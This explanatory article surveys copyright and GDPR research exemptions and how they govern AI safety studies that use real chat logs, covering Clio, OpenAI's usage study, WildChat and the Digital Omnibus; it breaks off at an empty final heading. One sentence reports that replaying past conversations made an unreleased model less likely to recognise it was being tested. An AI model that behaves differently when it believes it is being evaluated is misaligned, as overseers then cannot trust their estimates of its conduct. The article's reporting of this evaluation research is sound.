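# Research exemptions in data and copyright law and the AI safety research they enable

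## What is a research exemption, and which laws does a safety study meet?

A research exemption is a legal rule that allows data or works to be used for research in ways that would otherwise need permission or have to meet stricter conditions. Both copyright law and data protection law contain such rules. Copyright gives authors and publishers control over copies of their text, images, recordings and software. Data protection law, which in the European Union is mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), governs what organisations may do with information about people. Many countries relax one or both for researchers, but the terms vary considerably.

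AI safety research, the study of how AI systems go wrong and how to prevent it, involves both data and copyright law because much of it uses real text and conversations. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from huge collections of text that other people wrote. Users then tell them about their jobs, debts and illnesses. Researchers who want to know why a model behaves as it does will sooner or later want to look at that text and those conversations.

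Permission to use material under copyright law does not count as permission under data protection law, or vice versa. The European Union's *Directive 2001/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), the foundation of its digital copyright law, explicitly leaves data protection rules unchanged.

### Why analysis involves copying

Text and data mining is the legal term for automated analysis of digital text, images or data to find patterns. Unlike a person reading a library book, a program has to copy a work to analyse it. To analyse a novel, for example, a researcher's computer downloads the file, strips out page numbers and formatting, cuts the text into the short fragments (tokens) that a language model takes as input, and loads them into memory. Each stage makes another copy, at least briefly, and a careful team keeps some of the copies so that colleagues can rerun the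 analysis.

Copyright gives the owner the exclusive right to copy a work, and the reproduction right in the European Union's 2001 directive covers copying at nearly every stage of a study. It applies to temporary and permanent copies, to fragments and whole works, and to copies made "by any means and in any form". Software can turn a list of tokens back into the original sentences, so it is hard to describe the list as anything except a copy. Owners also control how a work reaches other people. In the EU, putting a work online for the public needs separate authority from copying it. In the United States, the U.S. Code's *Exclusive rights in copyrighted works* gives the owner the right to reproduce a work, to prepare derivative works from it and to distribute copies. A team that has lawfully copied an article for analysis does not automatically have the right to post it.

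Copyright protects the way an author expresses something but not the facts. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) notes in its recitals (the explanatory preamble) that mining bare facts needs no authorisation under copyright law, and that some mining involves no copying. The 2001 directive also exempts fleeting copies that form an essential part of a technical process, serve only a lawful use or a network transmission, and have no economic significance of their own. This exemption may cover a passage that a program loads, measures and deletes, but probably not a million passages kept on a university server for three years.

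Some scholars think the reproduction right should cover only uses "of the work as the work", such as printing a novel for people to read, and that a program that counts patterns makes no such use. EU lawmakers instead assumed that mining needed an express exception for legal certainty, as the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The New Copyright Directive* explains. In practice, then, a European researcher who copies protected works for mining has to find a rule that allows it.

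### Closed exceptions and open tests

A closed exception permits copying by anyone who meets a fixed list of conditions. Anyone who misses one must find another exception or ask permission. Under an open test, a court decides each dispute by weighing a set of considerations.

The EU's system is strictly closed because the 2001 directive contains an exhaustive list of exceptions, and national parliaments may not add to it on their own. The exception for scientific research was optional for member states and covered only non-commercial purposes. By 2019 lawmakers had concluded that this left universities unsure whether they could mine even the journals they paid for, since a subscription contract might forbid it. They added two mandatory exceptions. The copyright scholars Margoni and Kretschmer describe one for research organisations and heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums,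 and another that anyone may use unless the copyright owner opts out.

Section 29A of the United Kingdom's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* is a short example of a research exemption. It lets a person who has lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, provided that the sole purpose is non-commercial research and the copy carries an acknowledgement where practicable. Passing the copy to someone else without the owner's authority, or using it for another purpose, infringes copyright. A project that met every condition at the time of copying can therefore lose the exception years later because of how the researchers share or use the copy.

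Article 30-4 of Japan's copyright law, in Japanese Law Translation's *Copyright Act* (1970), permits data analysis and any other use in which nobody's purpose is to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments the work expresses, unless the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. The permission is not limited to research. *The Flexible Copyright Exception for 'Non-Enjoyment' Purposes*, a legal analysis of the provision, notes that it took effect in 2019, covers commercial data mining, and differs widely from the American approach.

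The American approach is fair use. Section 107, the U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights*, lists "scholarship, or research" among its examples of purposes that may be fair. A research purpose does not settle the matter, because courts must weigh four factors, including whether the use is commercial and how it affects the market for the work. When Congress wrote the doctrine into statute in 1976, the House committee thought a general definition impossible and held that "each case raising the question must be decided on its own facts". The committee also refused to create a specific exemption for educational and scholarly copying, though it conceded that teachers needed more certainty.

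A British doctoral student can read section 29A and form a fair idea of whether a project fits, but has little legal protection if the project uses a method that Parliament did not foresee. Fair use can cover techniques that arrived after the 1976 statute, because Congress left the courts free to adapt the doctrine, but an American researcher may get a firm answer only by being sued.

### Personal data, controllers and legal bases

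The GDPR's first chapter, *General provisions*, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. The European Commission's *Application of the GDPR* lists internet addresses and cookie identifiers as examples, and also includes separate pieces of information that together identify a particular person. For example, a chat in which the user mentions being the only vet in a small named town and asks about a new diagnosis is still personal data after the username is deleted. Replacing names with codes (pseudonymisation) does not change this as long as someone can use the data to re-identify the person. Only irreversible anonymisation takes data outside the regulation. The definition of "processing" is also broad and includes storing, consulting and erasing data.

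The controller is the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. If a university decides to study the vet's chat, the university is the controller, and the researchers act on its behalf. A cloud company that only stores the file on the university's instructions is a processor, which has fewer duties. If a university and an AI company jointly decide a study's purpose and methods, they are joint controllers and must agree on who is responsible for which duties. The regulation applies to organisations established in the EU, wherever they process the data, and to organisations elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

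Every controller needs a legal basis, one of the grounds on which the GDPR permits processing. The European Commission's *Legal grounds for processing data* lists six: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, a task in the public interest, someone's vital interests, and the organisation's own legitimate interests where these do not override the individual's rights. One example of consent is *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a study of how demanding people find their exchanges with chatbots. Participants chose whether to share their ChatGPT or Gemini histories, were paid, and had their identities removed before the researchers saw anything. Consent covers only the person who gives it, so a participant who shares a chat about a sister's depression also shares the sister's personal data, although she was not asked for consent.

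Information about her depression also falls into the GDPR's special categories, which get stricter protection because they concern matters such as health, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. To use such data, a controller must meet a further condition, such as obtaining explicit consent or relying on a law that authorises the research. Other GDPR rules are looser for scientific research, especially when it reuses data collected for another purpose.

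Much therefore depends on the meaning of "research". Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, points out that no EU instrument defines the word in its operative provisions, although copyright law relies on it repeatedly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a definition for the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported that they want to keep the current definition of personal data. Talks with the European Parliament are still to come, and in late November Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* called for a definition of research based on method, not expected usefulness. The existing text applies until the negotiators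 agree.

### What real data reveal

Researchers could avoid most of these rules by inventing their data. A made-up conversation has no data subject, and a story a researcher writes for an experiment has no outside owner. Invented data is enough for some purposes, such as testing whether a model can memorise at all. A team can plant an invented sentence in the model's training text and see whether the model later repeats it.

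The planted sentence will not show what a deployed model has memorised, so researchers must compare the model's output with its training text, which includes books, articles, code, web pages and any private details a crawler collected. This text also shows where a behaviour may have come from. If a model gives dangerous advice about a medicine, researchers can only tell whether that advice was in the training text by checking the original documents.

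User conversations often include requests that no tester would have thought of, because researchers write test questions about the misuse and misunderstandings they already expect. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that groups millions of conversations with the Claude assistant into broad patterns, so that Claude's developers can see how people use it without reviewers reading each chat.

Posts on social platforms and forums show how people interact, including how a rumour spreads, how a harasser rewords an insult to get past a filter, and how readers respond to machine-written text. A language model can produce thousands of imitation threads, but they carry that model's habits, which is a problem if the study is about those habits.

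Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an answer. A small network trained on invented text can demonstrate that some internal mechanism is possible, but finding out whether that mechanism formed in a system that millions of people use means examining that system's weights. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models. Weights are legally odd because a model that has memorised a poem or a home address may hold it in a form that nobody can read directly but that the right prompt will bring out.

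### A worked example

Suppose a university team wants to understand the internal workings of an open-weight language model. It gathers a million passages from e-books its library licenses, web pages it collects automatically, and chats people have had with an AI assistant. It runs each passage through the model and records the internal activity, the long lists of numbers the model computes to predict the next word. A second program searches those numbers for features, which are patterns that recur whenever a passage has a particular quality. One feature might respond to threats, another to legal disclaimers, and another to writers in distress.

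To label a feature, the researchers sort the passages by how strongly each one activates it and read those at the top. Those passages are the evidence for the label, so the team wants to print the most revealing ones in its paper and put more online for other researchers to check. Two years later, a company offers to license the tool to monitor its own chatbot for warning signs.

The team faces four questions, and the answers depend partly on where the university is, so the example leaves the country open.

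A research team that wants to copy passages from books and web pages cannot ask every owner for permission, because there are thousands of them. The team has to know whether a research exemption covers a study that is about an AI model and uses the books as test material.

The team needs a legal basis for processing the personal data in the chats, web pages and biographies, and must meet a further condition for passages about anyone's health. The chats are the obvious concern, particularly those that the distress feature picks out.

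Even with a copyright exemption, digital locks or contracts may restrict the team. The e-books may have digital locks (encryption or login controls). The websites and the assistant have terms of service, and the model has its own licence.

In *Text and Data Mining (TDM)*, the University of Sheffield tells its researchers never to share the texts they copied under the UK exception, though they can normally publish their code and findings. A passage printed to show what a feature responds to is both a copied text and a finding. The company's offer to license the tool the team built from its copies adds a commercial purpose that was absent when the team made them.

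## What does data protection law allow when a project counts as scientific research?

The GDPR relaxes particular duties for scientific research in several separate articles, each with its own conditions. A project that qualifies can reuse data collected for another purpose, keep it for longer and sometimes refuse a request to delete it. The project still needs a legal basis and has to protect the people in the data.

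### Reusing data that someone collected for another purpose

Under the GDPR, a controller that wants to use personal data for a new purpose must normally work out whether that purpose is compatible with the ones it specified when it collected the data. Article 6(4) lists the factors to consider, including the link between the purposes, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and the safeguards. If the controller has the safeguards that Article 89(1) requires, Article 5(1)(b) treats further processing for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, and the controller does not have to apply this test.

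*Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) is a draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national data protection authorities agree how to apply the GDPR. It covers the presumption that research is compatible with the purpose for which data were first collected. Under the draft, when one controller passes data to another for research, neither has to run the compatibility test, so an AI company that gives chats to a university can skip it. But a controller that collected data for research and then wants to use them for something else, such as improving a product, has to run the test.

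The presumption that research is compatible with the original purpose does not by itself make the processing lawful, which Article 5 requires separately. Recital 50 of the GDPR confuses the matter by stating that compatible processing needs no separate legal basis. In the EDPB's cautious reading, a controller may be able to keep its original legal basis but has to check that it also suits the research.

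The original legal basis often carries over to research if it was a public-interest task or a legitimate interest. Consent is harder to carry over, because someone who agreed to one use did not agree to the next. A contract is no easier. In the earlier example of a university team studying a language model, the AI company's contract with a user covers processing the user's question to answer it. Letting a university read a million chats isn't necessary to answer anyone's question, so the company would need another basis for that, most likely legitimate interests.

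The draft guidelines give the example of a research institute that collects public social media posts to study a written dialect, then wants to use them to build a spelling app for a follow-up project. The institute can skip the compatibility test, but it still has to weigh its interests in the new project against those of the people who wrote the posts.

### Keeping data longer and using sensitive data

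Controllers must normally delete or anonymise personal data once they no longer need them for the purpose at hand. Article 5(1)(e) allows longer storage if the controller will use the data only for research, archiving or statistics. The EDPB accepts that a team may keep data after a project ends so that others can verify the results, for example during peer review. A controller may also keep data for later projects if those projects are reasonably foreseeable and it can name at least the area of research, since "scientific research" alone is too general. The controller must also regularly review whether it still needs the data, and in what form.

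An interpretability team could keep the chats behind a published feature label for as long as other researchers need to check the label. A company that keeps chats both for research and to improve its chatbot cannot use the longer storage period allowed for research to keep them for the chatbot.

Special-category data require a further condition. Article 9(2)(j) of the GDPR provides one for research, but a team cannot rely on it alone, because the processing must be based on an EU or national law that is proportionate and contains specific safeguards. The rules therefore vary by country. Section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, for example, allows research on special-category data without consent if the research needs the data and the controller's interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. Member states may also add their own limits for genetic, biometric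 and health data.

Where no law covers a project, researchers can ask for explicit consent. Another condition applies to data that people have manifestly made public themselves. That may cover a public social media post in which someone discusses her own depression, but not anything the post reveals about her sister.

### Informing people and answering their requests

A controller that gets personal data from a source other than the people described must normally tell those people, usually within a month. Article 14(5)(b) lifts this duty, particularly for research, where telling them is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the research. A team with a million web passages can hardly write to everyone mentioned in them, but it must still protect those people's interests, which includes publishing the information it would have sent them, for instance on a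 project website.

An AI company that wants to study its own users' chats must tell the users about this new purpose before it starts. It collected the data from them, so Article 13 applies, which has no exception for disproportionate effort. The Digital Omnibus would add an exception for research.

Article 17(3)(d) lets a controller refuse to erase data used in research, but only so far as erasure is likely to make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Deleting one person's chats from a collection of a million would rarely do that, though deleting them from a small test set that several laboratories use to compare models might.

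People can also object to the use of their data in research on grounds relating to their own situation. Under Article 21(6), the controller may then continue only if the processing is necessary for a task in the public interest. The EDPB would let a controller reject an objection where its legitimate interest coincides with a public interest under EU or national law. This could let a company continue a safety study, but the company would have to identify a law that establishes that public interest.

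### What Article 89 does

All six of these research provisions refer to Article 89(1), which requires researchers to have appropriate safeguards for people's rights, in particular technical and organisational measures that keep the data to the minimum the research needs. Pseudonymisation is one such measure, where the research allows it. If researchers can achieve their purpose with data that no longer identify anyone, they must use such data.

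Under the EDPB's draft, researchers should use anonymous data if they can, coded data if they cannot, and data that directly identify people only where strictly necessary and proportionate. The draft's other suggested safeguards include independent ethical oversight, secure computing environments, confidentiality agreements and protective measures when publishing results.

Article 89(2) of the GDPR allows the EU or a member state to pass a law limiting four rights when personal data is used for research: the rights to access one's data, to have it corrected, to restrict its processing and to object to its processing. The law may limit these rights only to the extent that they would be likely to make the research impossible or seriously impair it, and the limits must be necessary for the research. A research team can't rely on Article 89(2) until such a law has been passed. If the processing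 also serves another purpose, the limits apply only to the research, under Article 89(4).

Neither paragraph is a legal basis for processing personal data, so a team that writes "Article 89" in the legal-basis box of its privacy notice has not given one.

### Choosing a legal basis

Consent has to be specific, which is difficult for researchers who do not yet know what they will look for. The EDPB allows broad consent, in which people agree to an area of research, such as oncology or criminology. By analogy, "how chatbots respond to people in distress" is probably specific enough, but "AI research" is probably too broad.

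In return for this flexibility, the controller has to give people more control. The draft mentions a web page on each project, a newsletter, an independent oversight body and an expiry date. In one example, a network of university hospitals collects patient data under a single consent for five years and then has to ask again before collecting more. If a project goes beyond what participants could reasonably expect, the controller should ask for their separate consent to that project, which the draft calls dynamic consent.

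An ethics committee may require people's consent to take part in a study. This consent is separate from consent under the GDPR, although one form can ask for both if it keeps the two requests distinguishable.

The public-interest basis requires an EU or national law that assigns the task to the controller. The EDPB cites Finland's Data Protection Act, the French Research Code and Swedish higher education law as examples. Public universities are the obvious users of this basis, but a private body can also rely on it if such a law covers its activities.

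Companies will more often rely on legitimate interests, a basis that public authorities cannot use for their official tasks. The company has to show that the processing is necessary and weigh its interest against people's rights. The EDPB considers that research can be a legitimate interest whether or not anyone profits from it, and that genuine research often deserves significant weight in the balance.

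### The six factors

The controller has to demonstrate that its project is scientific research. The EDPB offers six factors for deciding whether a project qualifies. If the project meets all six, the controller can presume that it does. If it misses some, the controller has to justify calling it scientific research, and the justification is stronger the more factors the project meets.

In one hypothetical safety project, a university team tests how a language model answers real requests for medical help, to find out when the answers become dangerous. In another, a company's safety team runs a similar test on its own users' chats shortly before the company launches a new model. This team reports to the managers who decide on the launch, and the company does not plan to publish anything.

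| Factor | University evaluation | Company's unpublished test |
|---|---|---|
| Methodical and systematic approach | Met, if the team has a research plan with a hypothesis, or a stated objective for exploratory work | Probably met, since testers usually follow a protocol |
| Ethical standards of the field | Met, if the team follows them. Approval by an ethics committee is good evidence | Doubtful, unless the company has some form of ethical review |
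| Verifiability and transparency | Met, if the team publishes its methods and results and others can criticise them | Not met. The draft allows for trade secrets and later publication, but this company plans to share nothing |
| Autonomy and independence | Met, unless a funder can dictate the method or block publication | Doubtful. The staff may be well qualified, but managers set the questions and control the results |
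| Aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing | Met | Partly met. Safer answers help users, but the knowledge stays in the company |
| Potential to add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways | Met, if the test does something new | Possible with a new method, unlikely for a routine check |

The university can rely on the presumption, but the company would have to argue that its safety test counts as scientific research. That argument looks weak, because the test somewhat resembles the draft's example of a project that fails, in which a retailer's marketing staff analyse customer sales data for the firm's private use. Although the safety test has a better purpose, it is no more open than the retailer's project.

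If the company's work did not count as scientific research, it could still be lawful on the basis of legitimate interests, which any business might rely on. The company would have to run the compatibility test, keep to the ordinary storage limits and do without the research exception to erasure. Chats about users' health would be the hardest to use lawfully, because the research condition in Article 9(2)(j) would not be available.

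The company could improve its position by committing to publish its methods and results after the launch, getting outside experts to review the plan, and letting its researchers report what they find. In another, similar example from the draft, an imaginary start-up called GSPM AI studies bias in generative AI with a university. The project has outside funding, goes through the university's ethical review and ends in a peer-reviewed paper. The start-up may still use the results commercially.

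The law gives less help to a pre-launch test than to a paper that appears a year later, which is odd because the test can prevent harm directly. The argument for the rule is that outsiders can check the paper. If outsiders didn't have to be able to check the work, a company could call almost any analysis of its users "safety research".

The EDPB adopted the draft for public consultation on 15 April 2026 and appears not to have finalised it by early December. EDPB guidelines do not bind courts, but they come from the authorities that enforce the GDPR.

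### Databases and preparatory work

Before analysing conversations, a safety team has to extract them, discard irrelevant ones, remove names and sort the rest. The European Data Protection Board calls this ancillary processing and accepts that it can count as research if it has a clear scientific objective. The research rules can therefore apply to removing names before a study begins, and to processing contact details to identify possible participants.

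A research data infrastructure (a database that an organisation maintains for future projects) can also qualify under the six factors. The draft describes a public education agency that holds coded school records. Researchers apply with a detailed plan, work on the records remotely and download only aggregated results that contain no personal data. They must be qualified, make their results public and get ethical approval to see sensitive data. These conditions count in the agency's favour. An organisation that posted chat logs for anyone to download would have no comparable conditions in its favour.

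### Four definitions of research

Whether the company's test counts as research also depends on whose definition applies. EU law has given scientific research special treatment since a 1992 directive on rental and lending rights, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Mission without definition no more?*.

Recital 159 of the GDPR says that scientific research should be interpreted broadly, to include technological development, applied research and privately funded research. The company's test could fit that description. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding like articles, and the EDPB adds that the concept "may not be stretched beyond its common meaning".

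The EU's Data Governance Act deals partly with the reuse of protected data held by public bodies. Its Recital 25 covers every type of research institution, however organised or funded, but excludes research that a business does to develop, enhance or optimise its products or services. The company's test would probably be excluded, because the company wants a safer product. The Digital Omnibus would repeal this Act and move its remaining rules elsewhere.

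The Commission's proposed Article 4(38) of the GDPR, which Wyber quotes in full, is more favourable to companies. Research "can also support innovation" and may serve a commercial interest. It must contribute to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in novel ways, follow the ethical standards of its field, and aim to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing. Unlike the six factors, the definition does not include independence, verifiable results or publication. The company would have a much better argument under this definition, though it would still have to explain how a secret test adds to general knowledge. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's Digital Omnibus Means for Researchers* notes that the omnibus defines research differently for the Data Act, another EU law, than for the GDPR.

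The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose research provisions took effect in February 2026, has the least demanding definition of scientific research. It covers any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded, commercial or not. Technological development qualifies on the same terms, but public health studies must be in the public interest. The Act also includes broad consent in the legislation itself. A company's careful safety test in Britain would have a good chance of qualifying as research, even if the company published nothing.

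### The Digital Omnibus in the Council and Parliament

In a joint opinion of February 2026, data protection regulators supported harmonising the concept of research and relying on legitimate interests as a legal basis for it, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. They opposed the omnibus package's change to the definition of personal data.

Privacy campaigners were warier of the research definition. An early compromise text in the Council, where member states negotiate, seems to have dropped it. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed this and the removal of other changes to the core of the GDPR. Some members of the European Parliament also want to delete the definition, because lighter duties would be based on it. Wyber, who writes on behalf of researchers, universities and libraries, replies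 that without a definition, regulators and courts would continue to decide case by case what counts as research.

The Council kept the idea. A note from its Presidency proposed a "principle-based" definition, and the draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), contains a recital close to the EDPB's factors. The recital refers to method, ethical standards, independence, verifiability and a contribution to general knowledge. It treats publishing results as one way to be transparent, subject to trade secrets. The controller has to assess and substantiate, case by case, its claim to be doing scientific research. This wording would leave the company with the unpublished test in roughly the same position as the EDPB's draft does.

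The June draft also softened a statement about legal basis. The Commission's recital treated lawful scientific research as pursuing a legitimate interest, while the draft provides only that research may do so. Both versions keep the other conditions of that legal basis.

Member states did not approve the June draft. A group led by Germany asked for more time, and the Council took the item off its agenda, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*. A second attempt on 7 October also failed, and ambassadors settled the mandate on 21 October (Rijo 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The wording on research may have changed between the June draft and the mandate. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, according to Rudl (2026), *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The German objections described there concern cookies and the lack of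 an impact assessment.

The mandate also contains a new article on pseudonymisation, which could matter as much to safety researchers as the definition of research. Under the June draft, coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no reasonably likely means of identifying anyone, even if the organisation that coded the data could still do so. A university that received such data could fall outside the GDPR and would not need a research exemption. Conversations are poorly suited to this approach, because what people write often identifies them, as with the small-town vet.

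In Parliament, the industry and civil liberties committees published a joint draft report on the Digital Omnibus on 25 June. It largely kept the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The report also left the Commission's definition of research mostly in place, but its two lead negotiators have since proposed opposing versions of that definition. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, follows the OECD's template for research and development. Marina Kaljurand, of the Socialists and Democrats, would limit research to autonomous work in the public interest and remove the sentence on commercial interests.

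Wyber reports that other amendments deal with AI directly. Several would confirm that developing, training, testing and validating AI systems can be scientific research if a project meets the general conditions. Others, from parties on the far left and far right, would exclude the development, training or optimisation of AI. The first set would help the company with its pre-launch test if it met those conditions. The exclusions might apply to a safety team that retrains a model to see whether a fix works, even at a university.

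The committees have more than 1,000 amendments to consider. Rijo reports that the privacy group noyb rated 248 of those from the European People's Party as weakening privacy. Science Europe welcomed the progress in the Council's mandate in late November, but asked negotiators to ensure that the definition of scientific research includes basic, exploratory and reproducibility research. Reproducibility research matters in AI safety because repeating another team's evaluation is worthwhile even if it finds nothing new.

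Rudl reports that Parliament should settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can start only after that.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, so researchers there do not need a legal basis to process personal data. The Common Rule, a set of federal regulations on human research, applies mainly to studies that federal agencies conduct or fund. It normally requires approval by an institutional review board (an ethics committee) and the informed consent of participants, with exemptions for some research on public information or on records from which the researcher cannot readily identify anyone. It usually does not cover a company's self-funded study of chat logs. The privacy rule under HIPAA, the federal health insurance law of 1996, restricts how health insurers, most healthcare providers and their contractors use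 medical information. These organisations may release it for research with the patient's authorisation, under a waiver from a review board, or after removing identifying details. HIPAA usually does not protect a diagnosis that someone describes to a general-purpose chatbot, because the chatbot's developer is neither a healthcare provider nor an insurer.

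## Which safety studies can run on people's real conversations and posts?

Even where the law would let a safety team study chatbot conversations, the team still has to obtain them, and the company that runs the chatbot has nearly all of them. Its own staff can study them. Outsiders can use the few collections that volunteers agreed to make public, or ask for access under a law or a contract. Who controls the data affects which questions a study can answer and whether others can check the result.

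### Studies inside the company

Clio is a tool the AI company Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. It takes a sample of conversations and has Claude answer the same question about each one, such as what task the user wanted done. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers. Claude looks at examples from each group and writes a title and a short description. There can be thousands of groups, so Clio sorts them into a hierarchy, where an analyst can open a broad category, such as writing help, and find a narrow one, such as dark comedy.

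Clio shows the analyst a description of each group of conversations and the group's size, never the chats. Claude has instructions to omit private information when it summarises a conversation and when it describes a group. Clio discards any group that comes from too few conversations or accounts, and Claude then removes any group whose description still reveals something private. When the developers checked the output from 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. They offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because such guarantees are hard to apply to free text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract private information from such summaries.

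To measure Clio's accuracy, the developers generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics, and Clio recovered the right category for 94% of them. They then ran it on a million chats from Claude's free and Pro users. Building web and mobile apps was the most common use, at just over 10% of chats.

Anthropic runs Clio with fewer privacy protections for safety work. According to *Clio*, these runs skip the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. One run found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Other runs showed that the filters for harmful chats wrongly flagged requests for CV help and discussions of combat in Dungeons & Dragons, and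 often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is a poor way to find one person planning serious harm. It also cannot prove that a kind of misuse never happens. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week, in which about 0.51% concerned elections or voting and about 0.002% broke Anthropic's election rules. If the 250,000 were a simple random sample, the second figure would represent about five conversations, enough to suggest that such abuse is rare on Claude but too few to show what forms it takes.

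OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT sampled about 1.1 million conversations, according to Harvard's D3 institute. Software removed personal details from the messages, and language models then labelled them using fixed categories, such as topic and whether they concerned work. The researchers saw the labels but not the messages. To link usage to people's jobs, they used a data clean room, a secure system that returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

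The study found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to more than 70% a year later. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up 78% of messages. Fixed labels make such trends easy to follow, but they can only count categories that someone thought to include. The study also left out business accounts, logged-out users and anyone under 18, as the United Nations University points out, so it can't show how ChatGPT treats children.

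Companies can also use old conversations to test new models. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes how OpenAI takes steps to protect privacy in past conversations, then replays them using an unreleased model. OpenAI found that this improved its estimates of how often the model would misbehave after launch. It also made the model less likely to recognise that it was being tested, which is hard to achieve with prompts written by testers.

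Outside researchers could not have run any of these studies and cannot fully check them. The company picks the question, labels the data with its own models, and decides what to publish. OpenAI offers downloadable figures that continue its 2025 study, so anyone can recalculate a trend, but nobody outside the company can read the messages to check the labels. Clio's developers acknowledge that competition discourages companies from releasing usage data.

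Users have reason to object too. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash probably does not expect the question to become research material, even when it is grouped with thousands of others about skin complaints. Clio's developers concede that some people may find the system invasive and trust AI assistants less as a result. They reply that the public needs to know how people use and misuse these systems, that the method keeps staff away from individual chats, and that disclosing such a tool is better than running it quietly. This is a fair defence of the ordinary runs but a weaker one of the safety runs, whose results can be traced to accounts. Those runs have to be justified by the need to stop abuse. In the EU, the company needs a legal basis under the GDPR even if a summary identifies nobody, because producing it involves processing personal chats.

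### Public collections

Researchers who want to read real conversations mostly turn to two collections. One is *WildChat* (2024), which gathered conversations through two free chatbots on the website Hugging Face, running OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Visitors needed no account but first had to accept an agreement on the collection, use and sharing of their data. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of the stories people write with chatbots, notes that the site asked for consent twice. The original release held a million conversations, and the team has since published a larger version.

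*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) also contains a million conversations, collected from April to August 2023 from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of different models, and from a demonstration of the Vicuna model. Visitors consented by accepting the site's terms of use, a less prominent request than WildChat's separate agreement.

Both teams used software to remove personal details, but it missed some. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found deeply personal disclosures in WildChat and alerted its maintainers, who then removed more. WildChat also includes some browser information and a code computed from each user's internet address, which let researchers link conversations that probably came from one person. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a search tool for such collections, followed one address to a user who seemed to work for an immigration firm and had pasted in sensitive information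 about clients who, unlike the user, had not agreed to publication.

Several recent safety studies depend on these collections:

- *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) examined hostility between people and chatbots in 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, covering 25 models.
- *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) investigated services that choose a model for each message according to its content. A log showing which model answered can then reveal that the message was about a sensitive topic, even to someone who never sees the text.

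The second study also shows how researchers can limit the intrusion. The team used automatic warning labels that came with the dataset to identify groups of sexual, self-harm, harassment and violence messages, and nobody on the team read the messages in those groups. The team also excluded every conversation flagged for sexual content involving minors.

Studies of public collections are the easiest to check, because anyone who doubts a label can read the conversation and another team can rerun the whole analysis. AI companies also rely on these collections for this reason. OpenAI, for example, checked its classifiers against messages from WildChat. Public collections are often the best material outsiders can get for studying how a conversation goes wrong turn by turn.

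The LMSYS and WildChat collections are much worse for estimating how common a problem is. People came to the LMSYS site to test and compare models, so it has unusually many hostile and explicit prompts. WildChat attracted heavy users, and because it needed no login, it may also have attracted people who wanted to push the model to produce forbidden content. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily activity in the later part of the enlarged WildChat collection and treated its results about individual users with caution. The paper's main data came from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and could not be released, so it repeated the analysis on WildChat to give others something to check. Neither collection can show what share of today's ChatGPT users talk about suicide, or how people behave with a chatbot that remembers their earlier conversations.

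*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), another study of storytelling in WildChat, answers the privacy objection by arguing that users consented explicitly and that without public data "all such information is locked inside for-profit companies". WildChat has also removed the conversations of some users who asked. The storytelling researchers require others to rebuild their dataset from the official version of WildChat, so their release doesn't restore deleted conversations. Copies that people downloaded earlier can't be recalled. The argument is persuasive for people who knew they were publishing their chats, but it doesn't help the immigration firm's clients.

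Some researchers ask volunteers for their chat histories and keep the raw text private. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan exported their ChatGPT histories, and a script in each participant's browser removed names and contact details before upload. The researchers warn that no automatic method reliably removes every identifying detail when someone describes a workplace, a family and several years of events. They will let other academics apply for part of the data under an agreement that bans re-identification and commercial use. Their caution seems justified, since *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) showed that AI systems can infer things about donors from histories stripped of identifying details.

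### Access under the Digital Services Act

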